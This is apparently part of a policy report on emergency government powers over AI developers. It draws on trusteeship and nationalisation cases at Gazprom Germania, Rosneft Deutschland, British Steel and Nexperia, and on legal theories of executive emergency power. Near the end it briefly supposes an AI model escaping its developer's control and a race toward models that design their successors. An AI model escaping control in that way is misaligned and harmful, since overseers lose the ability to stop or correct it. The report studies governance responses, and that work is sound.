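Suppose three American developers and one Chinese developer are each a few weeks from training a model that can design its own successor without human help. As in the earlier example of staggered developers, halting one company gains little if its rivals continue. The law would need to allow a single order, based on one finding, that halts every training run above a stated level of capability or size. This would widen the scope of a halt order but require no new kind of remedy.

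Observers matter more here than in the other scenarios, because each company will suspect the others of continuing in secret, and observers at all three could reassure them. But no American order would bind the Chinese developer, and Rasser thinks Chinese companies may not be far behind. Taking over the American companies would not solve this and might make it worse, because the government would then be running one side of the race. A race could also last for years, far longer than the weeks an emergency order should last. Dealing with a race requires an agreement between governments and permanent rules, which no emergency power can provide.

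### Four companies where governments tried less than ownership first

None of the following cases involves AI. Three of them show what pushed governments from control to ownership. They cannot show whether the three remedies would be enough, because in each the state soon had management control, which the proposal would forbid.

**Gazprom Germania** sold gas across Europe and controlled 28% of Germany's gas storage. On 4 April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the German economics ministry made the federal network regulator the company's trustee. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH* attributes this to an unclear transfer of the company's shares to a firm abroad, which German law prohibited without prior notification. Four days later the regulator decided that the company would appoint an administrator with full power of attorney. On 14 April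 the regulator said that "no nationalisation has taken place", according to Reuters' *Gazprom Germania has not been nationalised* (2022).

On 14 November the government nationalized the company, by then renamed SEFE. It cut the share capital to zero, which removed Gazprom as owner, and a state holding company put in €226 million. *Germany* (2022), from the Polish research centre OSW, explains why trusteeship was no longer enough. Russia had imposed sanctions on the company in May and stopped supplying it, so it had to buy gas elsewhere at prices many times higher. Its losses exceeded its equity by more than €2 billion, and banks and insurers were leaving. It needed about €7.7 billion, and a government that put in that much would want to own the company. OSW thinks Berlin held back at first for fear that Moscow would cut off all gas to Germany, and that this reason disappeared when deliveries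 ended in August.

EU rules now require Germany to sell at least 75% of SEFE by the end of 2028, according to Harici's *Former Gazprom unit SEFE targets €2 billion capital hike*. The sale process began in October 2026, according to a press report relayed by the Russian agency ПРАЙМ in *СМИ* (2026).

**Rosneft Deutschland**, owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, holds stakes in three German refineries. The same regulator became its trustee in September 2022 because business partners were abandoning it, and a federal court upheld the order the following March. More than four years later it is still in trusteeship. OSW's *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft’s German assets from US sanctions* (2026) reports that Berlin prefers a voluntary sale, because expropriation would probably bring Russian retaliation and compensation claims.

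The short time limit on this power protects a company from its government, but here it also made the company's suppliers wary. Each trusteeship order lasted at most six months, and the government renewed it six times. When the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft in October 2025, it exempted the German companies only until April 2026, and some contractors refused to sign agreements beyond that date. Germany then passed a law within a month allowing an open-ended trusteeship, and the United States made the exemption indefinite a week after the new trusteeship order.

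The open-ended order comes close to ownership. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *PCK-Raffinerie Schwedt*, the European Commission classed the change as a takeover, while the economics minister continues to rule out nationalization. Rosneft sued, and the government says the case is on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026). Michael Kellner, a former junior minister who failed to get nationalization through the previous coalition, told MOZ in *PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt* that, in hindsight, Germany should have expropriated Rosneft at once.

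In spring 2025, **British Steel**'s Chinese owner, Jingye, was considering closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain that make steel from raw materials. The government recalled Parliament on a Saturday in April, and Parliament passed a special measures law that day. The law let ministers order the company to keep the furnaces running and set criminal penalties for executives who refused (Curation Corp, *UK passes emergency legislation to keep British Steel plant operational*). Officials reached the site before the bill had passed, and the business secretary was already calling public ownership the "likely option" (Newsio, *Emergency bill to protect British Steel becomes law*, 2025).

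The state then ran British Steel for 15 months without owning it, while talks with Jingye failed. Parliament passed a second law, and the government nationalized the company on 16 July 2026, as The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026) reports. An independent valuer will decide whether Jingye receives any compensation. Jingye calls the offer "virtually zero" and has begun consultations under an investment treaty, according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026).

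**Nexperia**, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products, also had a Chinese owner, Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law that had never been applied before to bar the company, for up to a year, from moving assets, changing its operations or replacing key staff without permission. Production continued. Separately, some of Nexperia's own managers went to a specialist company court in Amsterdam, which suspended the Chinese chief executive, gave an independent director the deciding vote and put almost all the shares under a court-appointed administrator.

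China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finishes about 70% of the chips the company makes in Europe, and carmakers warned of stoppages. The minister suspended the order on 19 November after talks with Beijing. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of the company and kept the chief executive suspended. The order did not allow the minister to remove the chief executive, but an independent court suspended the chief executive within a week on evidence from insiders. This is a good model for dealing with an AI developer whose managers are the problem.

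#### Why some went further

Governments had to cover losses at both Gazprom Germania and British Steel, and neither company's owner would cooperate on terms the government accepted. Rosneft's refineries kept working, and the German government feared the consequences of expropriation more than it wanted the assets. At Nexperia, even a limited order provoked severe retaliation, so a seizure would probably have provoked at least as much.

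A wider power at the start might have saved British Steel 15 months of uncertainty, but ministers would have had to settle the terms of ownership in a single Saturday. The later law has a public interest test and independently assessed compensation, according to UKPOL's *British Steel Nationalisation Bill Begins Passage Through Parliament*. Seizing Gazprom Germania in April would have risked an earlier end to Russian gas while storage was low, and trusteeship gave Berlin time to prepare. Kellner has the better case on Rosneft, though he is judging with hindsight. Four famous cases can't show how often limited intervention succeeds, because short interventions that work attract little attention.

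In the German and British cases the government wanted to keep something running, which costs money every day and needs managers. Most AI emergencies call for stopping something, which creates much less pressure to take ownership. The exceptions are cases where a long halt has bankrupted the developer or essential services can't do without the model.

### Whether officials would keep to the list

A narrow law matters less if officials ignore it in a crisis. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that officials largely do. In their account, only the executive has the information and speed that a crisis demands. Legislators know this and fear blame for a disaster, so they pass broad laws. Judges defer for the same reasons, and by the time they are willing to challenge the executive, the crisis is over. Posner and Vermeule think elections, public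 opinion and the need to be believed restrain presidents more than statutes do.

The 2008 financial crisis supports the theory. Congress rejected the Treasury's bank rescue, then passed it four days later after share prices had fallen sharply. In December the Senate blocked a separate rescue for carmakers, and eight days later President Bush lent them money from the fund that Congress had created for financial institutions. The seventh order keeping the Campbell coal plant open, issued after a court had ruled the first one unlawful, also fits the theory. The Supreme Court's tariff decision and Judge Lin's rulings count against it, but they came after the challenged measures had already done harm for weeks or months.

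The theory implies that a narrow law does both less good and less harm. If an honest president will do whatever is needed in a real catastrophe, a short list of powers does the public little harm. A dishonest president may also ignore the list, although the voters on whom Posner and Vermeule rely could at least see the breach.

Oren Gross, another law professor, proposes in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that officials who think a catastrophe requires an illegal act may commit it if they openly admit what they did. The public then decides, through the legislature, prosecutors, juries or elections, whether to approve the act or punish it. Because officials don't know in advance what the public will decide, they should break the law only when the danger is very great. Under this model, an AI law would keep its three remedies, and a president who took over a developer would have to say publicly that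 the takeover was illegal and ask Congress to approve it afterwards.

Gross's proposal would deter officials from inventing emergencies only if they could realistically be punished. In *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes. That leaves impeachment and elections, which matter little to a second-term president whose party controls the Senate. Legislators may also approve a takeover while they are still frightened. The proposal depends on officials admitting that they broke the law, but an official who has invented an emergency will claim that the law allowed everything.

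Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, would allow emergency powers but make them progressively harder to keep. His proposal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written about terrorism, would let the executive act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the powers for about two months, and each later two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A president's party with 53 of 100 seats could grant the first extension by itself, but would need 7 opposition votes for the next, then 17, then 27.

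This guards well against false emergencies, because opposition legislators have the least reason to go along with one. But 21 legislators could eventually end the powers during a real emergency, for good or bad reasons. That risk is easier to accept if the vote applies only to measures beyond the closed list, so that the narrow remedies remain available under their own time limits.

### A reserve option

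A legislature could keep the closed list and say in advance that anything more needs a new law, which legislatures can pass quickly when they want to. This would cover steps such as appointing a government manager, compelling use of a model or taking ownership.

| Law | Time taken |
|---|---|
| British Steel special measures, 2025 | One day |
| US authorisation of force after 11 September 2001 | Passed in three days, signed in seven |
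| US bank rescue, 2008 | 13 days from the Treasury's proposal |
| German open-ended trusteeship, 2026 | About one month |
| British Steel nationalization, 2026 | About two months |

All five laws in the table passed, so it leaves out emergencies in which legislators deadlocked. Legislators have often disagreed about AI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported in July that lawmakers had not reached consensus on any federal framework.

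Even a one-day delay is too long to stop a theft or an escaping model, but a government takeover of the developer would also be too slow. The delay matters most when managers cannot comply or when the state needs a model to repel an attack. Contracts and a court-appointed administrator can meet much of the need in those cases. A race among developers unfolds over months, which leaves time to legislate.

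Fear can also produce a bad law. Congress's 2001 authorisation of force was a single sentence, and presidents relied on it for more than twenty years, including against groups that did not exist when Congress voted. The 2025 British Steel law had no expiry date. Legislators could guard against this by drafting the wider bill before an emergency, with a narrow purpose, compensation for owners and an expiry date, and passing it only if they need it. A rule could guarantee a vote within 72 hours. But a ready-made takeover bill would make a takeover easier to propose, and a frightened majority could still delete the safeguards.

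A vote might help a dishonest official, because courts are much more likely to uphold a takeover that Congress has approved. In the earlier worked example, a seizure was worth 100 to the official and did political damage of 30. If a new law would raise the chance that courts uphold the seizure from 0.5 to 0.9, the official can expect to gain whenever the chance of winning the vote exceeds one third (30 ÷ 90). A president with a loyal majority would easily meet that condition. Requiring 60% from the first vote onward would make winning much harder, but it would also let 41 legislators in 100 block a genuine rescue.

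The US Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person or company without a trial. A takeover law written for one developer would invite a challenge on that ground, so the draft should apply to any developer that meets a stated test. Britain's second steel law was written this way. Its long title, on UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026) page, refers to "a steel undertaking" without naming British Steel.

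The reserve option is still better than writing the wider powers into the emergency law now. It would let an honest government ask for more in most of the slower scenarios, and it would force a dishonest one to persuade several hundred legislators in public. For it to work, the list has to include the milder orders that the scenarios call for. The government must be able to order companies to disconnect machines, restrict access, or stop running a named model, and to bind cloud companies and every developer at once where the danger requires it. These orders only make a company stop something. Without them, a government facing an ordinary incident would have to ask for emergency legislation, and legislators might get used to granting it.
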